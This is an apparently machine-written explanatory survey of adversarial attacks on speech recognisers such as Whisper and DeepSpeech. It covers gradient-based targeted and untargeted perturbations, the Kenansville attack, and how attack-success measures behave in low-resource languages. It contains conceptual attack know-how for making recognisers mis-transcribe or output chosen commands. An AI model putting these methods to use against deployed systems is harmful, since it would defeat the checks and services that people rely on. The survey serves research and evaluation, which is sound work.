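# Adversarial attacks on speech recognition in low-resource and non-English languages, and how their success depends on the recogniser's accuracy

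## Speech recognition, adversarial audio and low-resource languages

A speech recogniser is a program that turns recorded speech into text. People use recognisers to dictate messages and caption videos, and platforms or governments can use them to search far more audio than anyone could listen to. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to a recording that makes a recogniser output the wrong words while people still hear the original ones. Researchers have studied these changes closely since the late 2010s, mostly in English, which recognisers transcribe well.

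In many languages, a recogniser gets a large share of the words wrong even when nobody has altered the recording. This could make attacks easier, or it could leave them less to achieve. A recogniser trained on only a few hours of speech may give the right word only slightly more probability than a wrong one, so a small change to the audio could be enough to cause an error. But if nine words in ten are already wrong, an attacker who wants to ruin the transcript can do little further damage, and a speaker who wants to escape automated listening is already largely protected without altering the audio.

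### From waveform to text

A digital recording is a list of numbers, typically 16,000 per second of sound, that trace the waveform. To turn the list into text, a recogniser first cuts the waveform into short frames and measures how much energy each frame has at different frequencies. A neural network then uses these measurements to compute probabilities for the sounds or characters they might represent. Finally, a search algorithm finds the text that best fits the probabilities.

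*Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) attacks DeepSpeech, an English recogniser that splits each second of audio into 50 frames and gives every frame a probability for each letter, for a space, and for a "blank" that means no character. To get text, the program merges repeated characters and then drops the blanks, so a, a, b, blank, blank, b becomes "abb". A quick search takes the most likely character in each frame, while the slower beam search keeps several candidate texts and chooses among them at the end.

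Older recognisers divided this work among separately trained parts. *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2022) describes one part for speech sounds, another for pronunciation and a third for likely word sequences. Developers now mostly train a single network to do everything. This helps an attacker, who can trace an error in the text back through every step to the individual numbers in the recording.

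OpenAI's Whisper, one of the most widely used recognisers, covers 99 languages, so transcription includes the extra step of setting the language. Its network has an encoder, which condenses the frequency features, and a decoder, which produces the text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, each depending on the tokens before it. One of the first tokens in that sequence specifies the language. Olivier and Raj (2022) explain in *There is more than one kind of robustness* that a language detector fills in this token if the user does not supply it, and the rest of the transcript depends on that guess. A wrong guess can spoil the whole sentence, and Olivier and Raj built an attack that targets only the language guess.

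Speech recognition can fail badly even without an attacker, as it does for Pashto, a language of Afghanistan and Pakistan. *Benchmarking Multilingual Speech Models on Pashto* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Whisper almost always misidentifies Pashto when it has to detect the language. Rahman therefore supplied the correct language token in every test, but Whisper-large-v3, the latest large version, still produced more than 99% of its transcripts in the letters of Arabic, Dari or Urdu, without any of the extra letters that Pashto needs. In *Omnilingual ASR*, Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) present Meta's recogniser for more than 1,600 languages. It accepts a code for the script as well as the language, and they found that this option removes most wrong-script errors.

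### Counting the errors

The standard score for a recogniser is its word error rate (WER):

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of words the recogniser replaced, $D$ the number it left out, $I$ the number it added, and $N$ the number of words the speaker said. Suppose someone says "she sold two goats at market" and the transcript reads "he sold goats at the market". That makes one substitution ("he" for "she"), one deletion ("two") and one insertion ("the") against six spoken words, so the word error rate is 3/6, or 50%. The clean error rate is the word error rate on unaltered recordings.

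The error rate can exceed 100% because there is no limit on the number of insertions. On Pashto, Rahman measured 100.6% for the small version of Whisper and 204.6% for the medium one, which has three times as many parameters. The medium model's output looked like a decoder stuck in a loop, repeating tokens that match nothing in the speech. A transcript is useless at either rate, so 200% is not meaningfully twice as wrong as 100%.

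Word error rates are also hard to compare between languages. Thai, for example, is written without spaces between words, which makes a word-based score unreliable. *BuzzASR* (Singh, Yadavalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that Whisper-large-v3 gets 50% of Thai words wrong but only 7.5% of characters. Many multilingual studies therefore use the character error rate, which applies the same formula to characters. In most languages it is lower than the word error rate, because one wrong letter makes a whole word wrong, so anyone comparing two studies has to check which rate each one used.

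### The size and aim of an attack

An attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to a recording $x$. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong transcript, while a targeted attack has to produce a sentence the attacker chose in advance, which is much harder. Carlini and Wagner thought untargeted attacks on speech mostly uninteresting, because turning "sentence" into "sentense" does little for an adversary. That is fair if the adversary wants to issue a false command, but one who wants to make a conversation useless to an automated listener only needs the transcript to contain enough wrong words, whatever they are.

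The usual measure of how loud the perturbation is, relative to the speech, is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

$$\mathrm{SNR}(\delta, x) = 20\left(\log_{10}\lVert x\rVert_2 - \log_{10}\lVert\delta\rVert_2\right)$$

The double bars stand for the overall magnitude of a signal. At 20 dB the speech has ten times the amplitude of the perturbation, and at 40 dB a hundred times, so a higher figure means a quieter attack. The ratio measures energy, which is only a rough guide to what a listener notices. A faint hiss in a pause can be more obvious than a stronger disturbance during a loud vowel.

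Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the recogniser's internal parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most send in audio and read the transcript. OpenAI and Meta have published the parameters of their multilingual recognisers, so anyone who downloads them has white-box access. Google has not released its Universal Speech Model, a comparable system for about 100 languages, so an outsider would have to mount a black-box attack or hope that an attack built on another recogniser also works on it.

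The standard white-box method uses gradients. Training a recogniser means lowering a loss $\mathcal{L}$, a number that is large when the network gives the correct text a low probability. The attacker leaves the network $f$ alone and changes the recording instead. For an untargeted attack, with correct transcript $y$ and a size limit $\epsilon$, the problem is

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

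and for a targeted attack, with chosen sentence $t$, it is

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\, t\big).$$

The gradient of the loss shows, for each number in the recording, whether a tiny increase would raise or lower the loss. Projected gradient descent, a method first used on images, repeatedly changes $\delta$ by a small step in the direction that helps the attack, and shrinks it back whenever it exceeds the limit. Olivier and Raj ran 200 such steps per recording, which took about two minutes on one data-centre graphics processor for the medium-sized Whisper model.

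In their tests on English audiobooks, the large Whisper model had an error rate of 1.6% on clean audio. Random noise as loud as the speech raised the rate to 32.6%. A perturbation computed by projected gradient descent raised it to 45.3% at 35 dB, where the speech had more than fifty times the amplitude of the perturbation. Whisper's vast training data had made it resistant to random noise, but this gave little protection against perturbations designed to cause errors.

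The targeted version has its classic form in the 2018 attack of Carlini and Wagner. They wanted the quietest perturbation that makes DeepSpeech output exactly the phrase $t$. "Outputs exactly $t$" is a yes-or-no condition, and gradient methods cope poorly with those, so they replaced it with a penalty:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c\,\ell(x+\delta,\, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

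The function $\ell$ measures how far the recogniser is from producing the phrase, $c$ sets the weight of $\ell$ relative to keeping the perturbation quiet, and $\tau$ is a ceiling on the perturbation's loudness relative to the recording. Each time the search found a perturbation that worked, they lowered the ceiling and searched again, until the search failed. On 100 recordings with ten target phrases each, they succeeded every time. The perturbations averaged −31 dB relative to the speech, which they compare to the difference between a quiet room's background noise and a person talking. Their scale compares peaks and, unlike the signal-to-noise ratio, gives lower numbers to quieter perturbations. They could also make DeepSpeech transcribe speech as silence, which is presumably what a person hiding from a recogniser would want.

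However, one example took about an hour to compute on a single consumer graphics card of the time, and the attack changed the audio file directly, with no loudspeaker, room or microphone in between. To adapt the method to Whisper, Olivier and Raj gave double weight in the loss to the first token of the transcript, which they found especially hard to change. Every size of Whisper then produced their chosen sentence for more than half of the recordings, though they tried only 17.

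All of this requires gradients from a trained model, but some attacks work without them, for instance by removing frequencies so weak that a listener doesn't notice they are gone.

The recogniser's accuracy affects the two gradient attacks differently. An untargeted attack raises a loss that starts low when the recogniser transcribes well. If the clean transcript is already mostly wrong, the loss is high before the first step, and the attack may account for little of the final word error rate. Comparing recognisers of unequal accuracy therefore requires a fairer measure than that rate alone. A poor recogniser gives a targeted attack no such advantage, because the attacker's sentence starts out improbable whether the recogniser is good or bad.

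### What "low-resource" means

A low-resource language is one with little transcribed speech to train a recogniser on. Keren and colleagues define low-resource as fewer than 10 hours of transcribed speech, mid-resource as 10 to 50 hours, and high-resource as more than 50. *MoLGE* (2026), a later study of multilingual recognition, uses the same limits. By these limits, Meta's collection has 249 high-resource, 881 mid-resource and 546 low-resource languages. Thousands of other languages are not in the collection.

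Many authors use "low-resource" more loosely, often for any language other than English or any language with few speakers. Both uses are misleading. In Singh and colleagues' combined test, Whisper-large-v3 had a lower word error rate in Spanish (4.6%), Indonesian (7.0%), Polish (7.1%) and Vietnamese (7.5%) than in English (8.6%). An attack that works in Spanish gives some evidence about attacks in languages other than English, but little about the effect of scarce data.

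The number of people who speak a language is also a poor guide to how well speech recognition serves it. Pashto has some 60 to 80 million speakers, about as many as Korean or Italian, yet Rahman found no earlier benchmark that compared multilingual recognisers on it using a shared public test set. *Automatic Speech Recognition for African Low-Resource Languages* (Imam, Sani and colleagues, 2025) reports that African languages with hundreds of millions of speakers between them have too few transcribed recordings, and that local institutions have too little computing power to make the most of those that exist. Whisper recognises Estonian, which has roughly a million speakers, far more accurately than Hausa, which has tens of millions.

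An attack paper that describes a language only as "low-resource" leaves unclear how accurately the recogniser transcribes it. Antall and Akhtar (2025), in *Assessing the Feasibility of Lightweight Whisper Models for Low-Resource Urdu Transcription*, apply the label to Urdu, although more than 230 million people speak it. They tested the three smallest Whisper models on about ten minutes of speech, a very small sample, and found word error rates of 67.1%, 53.7% and 33.7%, with the larger models making fewer errors. On a much bigger test, Singh and colleagues measured 22.8% for the large Whisper model. At that rate the model gets roughly three words in four right, so an attack has many correct words to corrupt. The same model's error rate for Pashto is 90%, which leaves far fewer.

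Scarce data only partly explains poor recognition. Singh and colleagues point out that at least 1,000 languages now have ten hours or more of transcribed speech. For many of these languages, nobody has used the recordings to train a good recogniser.

### How accurate recognisers are now

For well-served languages, error rates are low and still falling. Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR, a recogniser from October 2026, has an average error rate of 3.74% over eight languages on Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud for Mozilla, according to the *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026). Improvements in these languages do not always extend to others. According to The Decoder's *Cohere releases open source model that tops speech recognition benchmarks*, Cohere's Transcribe model took first place on a public leaderboard with an average word error rate of 5.42%, but it supports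 only 14 languages. *Emilia2* (2026) collects published figures in which the newer Qwen3-ASR has a lower error rate than Whisper-large-v3 in English (3.35% against 4.08%) but a higher one over a wider set of 30 languages (12.60% against 8.16%).

Singh and colleagues made the widest recent comparison by language, testing several recognisers on 102 languages. They used Common Voice and FLEURS, a set of recordings of speakers reading translated Wikipedia sentences. They also made their own recognisers by fine-tuning Whisper (training it further) on up to 100 hours of speech in a single language. The table shows some of their word error rates, in per cent, with the better of their two main fine-tuned versions in the last column.

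| Language | Whisper-large-v3 | Omnilingual ASR (7B) | Whisper fine-tuned on the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 4.6 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| English | 8.6 | 13.6 | 9.7 |
| Urdu | 22.8 | 99.7 | 26.8 |
| Estonian | 27.7 | 16.2 | 5.6 |
| Swahili | 58.0 | 17.0 | 18.3 |
| Hausa | 89.2 | 27.5 | 18.5 |
| Pashto | 89.7 | 28.8 | 31.4 |
| Yoruba | 101.3 | 50.3 | 60.0 |
| Amharic | 154.0 | 30.5 | 26.1 |

Recognition accuracy within a language depends on the recogniser. Across the table's rows, the same Hausa recordings go from nine errors per ten words to fewer than two. The high error rates in the Whisper column therefore don't mean that Hausa and Amharic are beyond the reach of automatic transcription, or hardly worth attacking. Attacking Hausa through plain Whisper is also quite a different experiment from attacking it through the fine-tuned copy, because the language's name is a poor stand-in for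 the clean error rate of the recogniser under attack.

The odd figure for Urdu probably has to do with script. People write Urdu in more than one script, as Keren and colleagues mention, and a transcript with the right words in the wrong script scores as almost completely wrong. Fine-tuning raised Whisper's word error rate in Finnish from 9.3% to about 25%, but over all 102 languages it cut the median character error rate from 15.5% to 7.6%, with the biggest gains in the languages where Whisper had been least accurate. Singh and colleagues caution that part of the improvement comes from training and testing on the same kind of recording.

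Published word error rates can understate how many mistakes a recogniser makes. One Pashto recogniser had a published rate of 14%, but when Rahman ran it on the FLEURS dataset, the rate was 59%. Another was published with a rate of 13.96%, but that figure matched its character error rate, and its word error rate was 35.4%. All these figures are for people reading prepared sentences aloud. Conversation is harder to recognise, but there is no public dataset of conversational Pashto to measure how much harder.

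In the evaluation by Keren and colleagues of Omnilingual, the largest recogniser, the best model kept its character error rate below 10% in 95% of high- and mid-resource languages, but in only 36% of low-resource ones, where the average was 18%. Many of those low-resource languages were tested only on a collection of mostly religious readings, so this recogniser, too, may well make more errors on a phone call or in a market than the figures suggest.

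The most extreme cases are languages with barely an hour of usable speech. *Hard to Be Heard* (Akavarapu, Daniel and Jäger, 2026) tested speech recognisers on Archi and Rutul, two endangered languages of Daghestan in the Caucasus. Archi has a few thousand speakers and one of the largest sound inventories on record, with 16 vowels and more than 70 consonants. Rutul has around 30,000 speakers. Without training on these languages, every recogniser tested had a word error rate of 98% or more, including OpenAI's commercial gpt-4o-transcribe. The lowest error rate was 40.2% after training on 45 minutes of Archi, and 69.7% after training on 75 minutes of Rutul.

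Recognition was worse for Rutul than for Archi, even though Rutul had more data. The Archi recordings are of two trained speakers reading under controlled conditions, while the Rutul ones are spontaneous speech from about 15 people, often with background noise. Defining low-resource by hours of speech is convenient, but it ignores the kind of speech. Within each language, however, quantity mattered a lot. Recognition of a given sound was close to zero when the training data contained very few examples of it, rose steeply once there were enough, and then levelled off. Akavarapu and colleagues conclude that scarce data explains many of the errors often blamed on the complexity of the sounds.

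The Archi recogniser with a 40.2% word error rate got only 9.9% of the characters wrong. Many of its wrong words were presumably off by a letter or two, and a reader who knows Archi might follow the transcript without much trouble. An attack could make such a transcript much worse while barely changing the word error rate, because a slightly wrong word that becomes gibberish still counts as one error.

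## Measuring attack success on a recogniser that already makes mistakes

Suppose an attack raises the word error rate of a recogniser for language A from 10% to 60%, and that of a recogniser for language B from 50% to 90%. Whether the attack works better in B depends on the measure of success, and the usual measures give conflicting results.

### Four measures and one example

If $c$ is the clean error rate and $a$ is the error rate under attack, the simplest measure of attack success is the rise in percentage points, $a - c$. Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) use it in *Speech Robust Bench*, which tests recognisers on 114 kinds of difficult audio, including attacks.

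Another common measure is the ratio, $a/c$. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) attacked live speech using a language model that predicts what the speaker will say next. They raised the error rate of an English recogniser from 2.05% to 35.63%, which they describe as a roughly 17-fold increase.

A third option is to count only the words that the recogniser got right before the attack, and ask what share of them it now gets wrong. If the recogniser adds no extra words, this share is

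$$\frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

*SoundBreak* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) measures attack success on models that answer questions about videos, counting only the questions a model answered correctly with the original audio.

For targeted attacks, researchers usually report the share of recordings transcribed exactly as the attacker wished, as Carlini and Wagner did.

| Measure | A (10% to 60%) | B (50% to 90%) | Suffers more |
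|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in word error rate | 50 points | 40 points | A |
| Attacked error divided by clean error | 6 | 1.8 | A |
| Correct words lost (ignoring insertions) | 56% | 80% | B |
| Exact matches with the attacker's sentence | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The recogniser for language A got 90 of every 100 spoken words right before the attack and 40 after it, while the recogniser for language B went from 50 to 10. A company that depends on transcripts in both languages loses more usable text in A, 50 words compared with 40. A speaker who wants to stop a recogniser from transcribing words it would otherwise have got right does better in B, where the attack removes 80% of those words, compared with 56% in A. Someone who only cares how much speech still gets through can compare the final figures of 40 and 10, but more than half of the words missing in B were already missing before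 the attack.

The rise and the ratio favour attacks on accurate recognisers because a low error rate has more room to increase. Without insertions, B's error rate can rise by at most 50 points, which would double it, and no recogniser with a clean error rate above about 6% can show a 17-fold increase. The ratio is also unstable when the clean rate is very low. If the recogniser that Xie and colleagues attacked had started at 1% and ended at the same 35.63%, the increase would have been 36-fold, with almost the same rise.

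The share of correct words lost runs from 0 to 100% whatever the clean error rate, so it is the fairest of these measures for comparing recognisers of unequal accuracy. But at a clean error rate of 90%, only ten words in 100 are correct, so a few words gained or lost by chance will change the result a lot. Calculating the share from two published error rates also gives only a net figure, because words the recogniser gets right only under attack offset words it loses.

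Public health researchers face the same difficulty. In *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, Houweling, Kunst and colleagues (2007) studied gaps between rich and poor in 43 countries and warned that the choice of measure can influence the conclusion. *Quantifying Inequalities in Childhood Immunization Using Summary Measures of Health Inequality*, which covers 92 countries, provides an example. In absolute terms, regional inequality was greater for vaccine coverage than for the share of children with no dose, but in relative terms it was smaller.

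All three error-based measures have to agree when the recogniser that starts out more accurate ends up less accurate. If A's error rate had gone from 10% to 95% and B's from 50% to 90%, the attack would have harmed A more by points (85 against 40), by ratio (9.5 against 1.8) and by correct words lost (94% against 80%). *Illustrations of interactions needed when investigating sleep* explains the general statistical rule that a difference in the size of an effect between two groups can appear or vanish when the scale changes, unless the groups swap places. Such a swap occurred among the six Spanish recognisers in the main comparison by Shah and colleagues, where the one with the fewest errors on clean speech made more errors under a gradient attack than the one that had started with the most.

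Error rates also depend on how researchers average them. The 35.63% that Xie and colleagues report comes from pooling the words of all recordings. When they averaged the error rates of individual recordings instead, they got 49.6%. Their perturbation lasts three seconds, so it presumably covers a larger share of a short recording than of a long one, and short recordings count for more in the second average.

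Exact-match rates vary in what they count. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) treats any wrong word as a failure, but counts a command as a success if at least one adversarial recording of it works. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) averages the results of playing the same attack audio through a loudspeaker ten times. A success rate of 70% could therefore mean that seven commands in ten had at least one recording that worked, or that a single recording worked on seven playings out of ten.

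### Which recordings enter the test

Many experiments attack only recordings that the recogniser already transcribes correctly. This is sensible within one language, since a transcript that was already wrong can't show whether the attack did anything, but it causes a selection problem when comparing languages.

Suppose errors occur independently in each word. The recogniser then transcribes a five-word sentence perfectly with probability $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ in language A and $0.5^5 \approx 0.03$ in language B. Out of 1,000 recordings in each language, about 590 of A's enter the test and only about 31 of B's. Those 31 will tend to be clear voices in quiet rooms, using common words. The recogniser probably scores the correct words in them well above the alternatives, so the attack has to do more to change the transcript, and the recogniser seems more robust in B than it would on ordinary speech.

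Real errors cluster in noisy recordings and difficult sentences rather than occurring independently, so more than 3% of B's recordings would probably qualify, but those recordings would be even less typical of the language. Selection removes a lot of speech even when the recogniser is good. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), the English recogniser Lingvo had a word error rate of 4.47% on 1,000 audiobook recordings, but it transcribed only 58.6% of them without a mistake.

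*Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019), which tests an attack that removes faint components of the sound, is unusual in addressing the bias that comes from testing only on speech a recogniser already gets right. The researchers wanted recordings of single words. They could have cut up recorded sentences and discarded whatever a strong recogniser got wrong, but they feared this would leave them with clean, easy speech. Instead they downloaded recordings of the 1,000 most common English words. That avoids filtering by the recogniser, although common words are probably easier than average too.

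The choice of phrases can also introduce selection. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, distorted spoken commands so that people heard noise but speech recognisers could still transcribe them. One of their ten recognisers, Intel's version of DeepSpeech, could not interpret the planned commands, such as "open the door" and "turn on the computer". The team replaced them with phrases from its training data, including "spinning indeed" and "now to bed boy". Their table lists a 100% success rate for every phrase. That figure is accurate for the phrases they tested, but an attacker who wanted that recogniser to open a door would have failed.

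Counting words instead of whole recordings reduces the problem. The share of correct words lost can be measured on half of B's words, whereas only 3% of its recordings qualify. Those words are still the easiest ones for the recogniser, however. A better design is to attack every recording, publish the error rates on clean and attacked audio together, and record whether each word was right before and after the attack.

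Some researchers avoid the selection by comparing the attacked transcript with the recogniser's own clean transcript rather than with what the speaker said. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2019) counts an attack as successful when it changes the clean transcript by more than half its length in characters. The high threshold is meant to exclude trivial misspellings. For an accurate recogniser, the two comparisons give nearly the same result. But if nine words in ten are already wrong, an attack can count as successful when it replaces one unintelligible transcript with another, even though no reader has lost any information.

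### Two ways in which poor accuracy limits an attack

An untargeted attack can only spoil words that the recogniser would otherwise get right. If there are few of these, the attack can spoil a large share of them and still do very little practical harm.

A targeted attack also requires a recogniser that can output the attacker's phrase. Gradient attacks can usually make a recogniser output "open the door" even if it is too weak to transcribe the phrase correctly when someone says it.

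The Lingvo experiment is a hard test of the assumption. The researchers used 1,000 other sentences from the same audiobook collection as targets. Judging by its accuracy on clean speech, Lingvo would have made at least one mistake in roughly 400 of them if it had heard the real recordings. The attack made it output all 1,000 exactly. An attack can succeed where recognition fails because it only needs some waveform close to the recording being altered that produces the target, whereas recognition requires the network to respond correctly to the sounds people make. The gradient helps the attacker find that waveform, which need not resemble the target sentence at all.

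Carlini and Wagner made DeepSpeech output 50 characters per second, which is its maximum and several times faster than anyone talks. They also made it transcribe five-second clips of classical music as sentences. Both attacks needed louder perturbations. Relative to the original audio, these averaged −18 dB for the first attack and −20 dB for the second, compared with −31 dB for ordinary targets.

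Under simulated room echo, Lingvo transcribed 31% of ordinary recordings exactly, but it produced the attacker's exact sentence for 63% of recordings with a clearly audible perturbation and 50% of those with a quieter one. Yet the quieter attack had a higher word error rate than ordinary speech, at 23% measured against the attacker's sentence, compared with 15%. This is probably because a failed attack garbles much of the sentence, while a recogniser that mishears real speech often gets only a word or two wrong.

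A gradient attack cannot make a recogniser that outputs only the letters a to z write Amharic script. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems, describes decoders that choose among dictionary words, which would rule out any phrase containing a word missing from the dictionary. *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (Markert, Mirdita and Böttinger, 2022) compares German with English but uses common words likely to be in the training vocabulary, so it does not test phrases unknown to the recogniser. All these experiments also used fairly accurate recognisers, and a recogniser with a 90% error rate might behave differently.

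A command disguised as noise, by contrast, works only if the recogniser transcribes it correctly. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues state that if a recogniser cannot transcribe the undistorted recording correctly, it will not transcribe the distorted one correctly either. The more reliably it transcribes a word, the more an attacker can distort that word, and the team exploited this by distorting each word separately. An attacker facing B's recogniser can still search for a speaker and a recording that it transcribes correctly, so a 50% error rate does not halve the success rate, but it does reduce the number of commands the attacker can disguise.

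### Error rates above 100% and languages with long words

Insertions distort the first three measures. In tests by Shah and colleagues, gradient attacks on Spanish speech raised the error rate of the small "base" version of Whisper from 14.8% on clean audio to about 174%. The formula for correct words lost then gives 187%, which is impossible because the share lost can't exceed 100%. The rise of 159.5 points is valid, but much of it comes from extra text the recogniser produced, so a recogniser prone to repeating itself will look more vulnerable than one that outputs nothing. To get a meaningful share of correct words lost, researchers have to match the transcripts word by word and leave out insertions.

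Word length also distorts word error rates, though less visibly. If an attack corrupts 5% of characters at random, a four-letter word stays intact with probability $0.95^4 \approx 0.81$ and a twelve-letter word with probability $0.95^{12} \approx 0.54$. The same attack produces a word error rate of about 19% in a language of short words and 46% in a language of long ones.

Spelling conventions can have a similar effect without any attack. K, Gopinath and colleagues (2024), in *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation*, collected pairs of valid ways to write the same sentence. In one Māori sentence, writing the word for computer as "roro hiko" instead of "rorohiko" gives a word error rate of 40% and a character error rate of 4.2%. Joining the words differently in a Malayalam sentence gives rates of 75% and 9.1%. An attack that only switched a recogniser from one valid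 spelling to the other would therefore look highly successful if measured by word error rate.

Character error rate reduces these distortions and agrees somewhat better with human judgement. K and colleagues had 20 people per language rate transcripts in English, Malayalam and Arabic. The ranking by character error rate matched the human ranking more closely in all three languages, with a correlation of 0.75 against 0.70 in English and 0.51 against 0.47 in Malayalam. However, the transcripts contained ordinary recognition errors, not errors caused by attacks.

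The character error rate is most useful when the word error rate has almost no room left to rise. Chen, Adeleke and Downey (2026), in *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages*, trained a recogniser on recordings of Uneme, an endangered language of southern Nigeria. It got 99.7% of words wrong but only 46.1% of characters. An attack could still corrupt more than half of the characters, but this would barely change the word error rate.

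However, the character error rate does not make all languages comparable, because one Chinese character carries far more information than one English letter. Insertions can push this rate above 100% too, and the universal perturbation of Neekhara and colleagues reached an average of 111%. In Yoruba, where tone distinguishes words, a wrong tone mark may count as a single wrong character and still change the meaning. Scoring software can hide even that single error. *Agentic Data Sampling Framework for Multilingual ASR via Linguistic-Aware Error-Driven Optimization* (2026) warns that cleaning up transcripts by the same rules in every language may delete meaningful parts of the spelling before the errors are counted.

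The choice between the two rates also depends on how the transcript will be used. A program that searches for exact keywords will miss misspelt words even when a human reader would understand them, so the word error rate is still more relevant for someone hiding from such a program.

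## Attacks that use signal processing instead of training data

Gradient attacks need a trained recogniser, which is an obstacle in a language that has no good one. A signal-processing attack needs no training, because it alters the sound by a fixed mathematical procedure. The best-known example, Kenansville, deletes the faintest parts of a recording. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* introduced the attack in 2019. Its name comes from a recogniser that transcribed an altered recording of "no evil" as "Kenansville".

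### Deleting the faintest components

The attack splits a recording into simpler signals that sum to the original, deletes every signal weaker than some threshold, and adds the rest back together. The attacker then runs the result through a recogniser, raising the threshold if the transcript is still right and lowering it to restore some sound quality if the transcript is wrong. Each step halves the range of possible thresholds, so the search approaches the smallest removal that causes an error. The attack took fewer than 15 queries per recording, compared with hundreds of thousands for an earlier black-box attack.

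The search uses the recogniser only to set one number, the threshold, for each recording. An attacker who can't query the recogniser can fix the threshold in advance and skip the search.

Suppose a sound has five components with magnitudes 10, 6, 3, 1 and 0.5. A component's energy is the square of its magnitude, so the total energy is 100 + 36 + 9 + 1 + 0.25 = 146.25. Deleting the two weakest components removes 1.25, or 0.85% of the energy. The perturbation is just the deleted part with its sign reversed, so the signal-to-noise ratio is

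$$10\log_{10}\frac{146.25}{1.25} \approx 20.7 \text{ dB}$$

The factor is 10 because these are energies; it would be 20 for amplitudes. Two of the five components are gone, but more than 99% of the energy remains. Deleting the third-weakest component as well would remove 7% of the energy and lower the ratio to 11.5 dB.

The researchers tried two ways of splitting a recording. The discrete Fourier transform uses sine waves at evenly spaced frequencies, which are the same for every recording of a given length. For a recording with samples $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$, the size of

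$$f_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i k n/N}$$

is the strength of the $k$-th wave. Singular spectrum analysis derives its components from the recording itself. It looks for patterns that recur along the waveform and ranks them by how much of the signal they account for. One pattern can mix several frequencies, so deleting it does not necessarily remove any frequency completely.

The paper calls the Fourier transform "data-independent" and singular spectrum analysis "data-dependent", where "data" means only the recording under attack. Neither method needs a speech corpus, so an attacker can apply either to a recording in any language.

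### Results on English words and sentences

The main test used recordings of 1,000 common English words and five recognisers: two from Google, Facebook's Wit, and the open-source DeepSpeech and CMU Sphinx. The researchers measured distortion as the mean squared difference between the original and altered waveforms. They counted audio as unintelligible if its distortion exceeded the average caused by GSM, the speech compression used in second-generation mobile phone networks. Both versions of the attack could make every recogniser get at least 85% of the words wrong while staying below that limit. The version using singular spectrum analysis generally needed less distortion than the one using the Fourier transform.

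The researchers call the ceiling extremely conservative because ordinary phone calls often have more distortion and people still follow them. But GSM was built to keep speech understandable at low data rates, and deleting components may do more damage for the same squared difference. *Attacks as Defenses* (Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, 2022), a later paper by some of the same researchers, describes such measures as a poor guide to what people can understand.

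Adding white noise, which has equal strength at all frequencies, is a cruder way to degrade the audio and was much less effective. It made Google's recogniser fail on only 35 of 100 single-word recordings. The noisy recordings scored 1.06 on a standard telephone quality scale from 1 (bad) to 5.

To test whole sentences, the researchers used 240 recordings of 24 speakers, ten sentences each, from TIMIT, a collection of American English speech. They altered about 7,600 speech sounds, one at a time, and checked whether the recogniser still got the word right. With the Fourier version, vowels were the most sensitive sounds on every recogniser and needed the least removal. The researchers suggest that recognisers learn the regular frequency peaks of vowels too rigidly. With singular spectrum analysis, all sounds were about equally vulnerable.

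Altering one sound often caused errors in the words after it too, because recognisers use earlier words to predict later ones. Wit transcribed an entire sentence about a dark suit and greasy wash water as "nope". The researchers compared the words in the transcripts before and after the attack, on a scale where 1 means the same words in the same proportions. Wit averaged 0.36 and Google's standard recogniser 0.78. They interpret this as about seven of the next ten words being wrong for Wit and two for Google. These are rough estimates, because the scale ignores word order and was not designed to count errors.

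The researchers also took altered recordings that had already fooled a recogniser and sent them through a real mobile phone call, over AT&T's network to an iPhone. Many still caused errors after the call. The Fourier version generally remained more effective than the singular spectrum analysis version, whose finer changes the researchers think compression removed. However, DeepSpeech and Wit often transcribed the Fourier version correctly after the call. Phone lines also cause some recognition errors, so the attack may not have caused every error.

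### Whether people can still understand the speech

To test intelligibility directly, the researchers recruited 89 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online task marketplace. Each person took an automated phone call, listened to a conversation of about a minute with the attack applied to some passages, and typed out what they heard. After incomplete and repeated entries were discarded, 61 people remained. Mean accuracy was 0.90 on the altered speech and 0.98 on the unaltered speech, a difference that did not meet the researchers' significance threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.024). They concluded that the attack does not impede human comprehension.

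This doesn't follow. A p-value of 0.024 means that if the attack made no difference to listeners, a gap at least this large would appear in about 2.4% of such studies. Missing the threshold means only that the evidence for a difference didn't meet a strict standard. A strict threshold is a sensible precaution when researchers want to show that an effect exists. These researchers wanted to show that there was none, and a stricter threshold makes that conclusion easier to reach.

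The published averages and test statistic are consistent with 60 of the 61 people getting the unaltered speech right and 55 getting the altered speech right, with five failing only on the altered speech and nobody failing only on the unaltered speech. If those counts are right, the 95% confidence interval for the loss of accuracy is about 1 to 15 percentage points. The study can't firmly establish a loss either, because the difference comes from only five people and an exact test for paired yes-or-no results gives a p-value of about 0.06. To show that the attack is harmless, the researchers would have had to decide how large a loss was acceptable and then test enough people to rule out a larger one.

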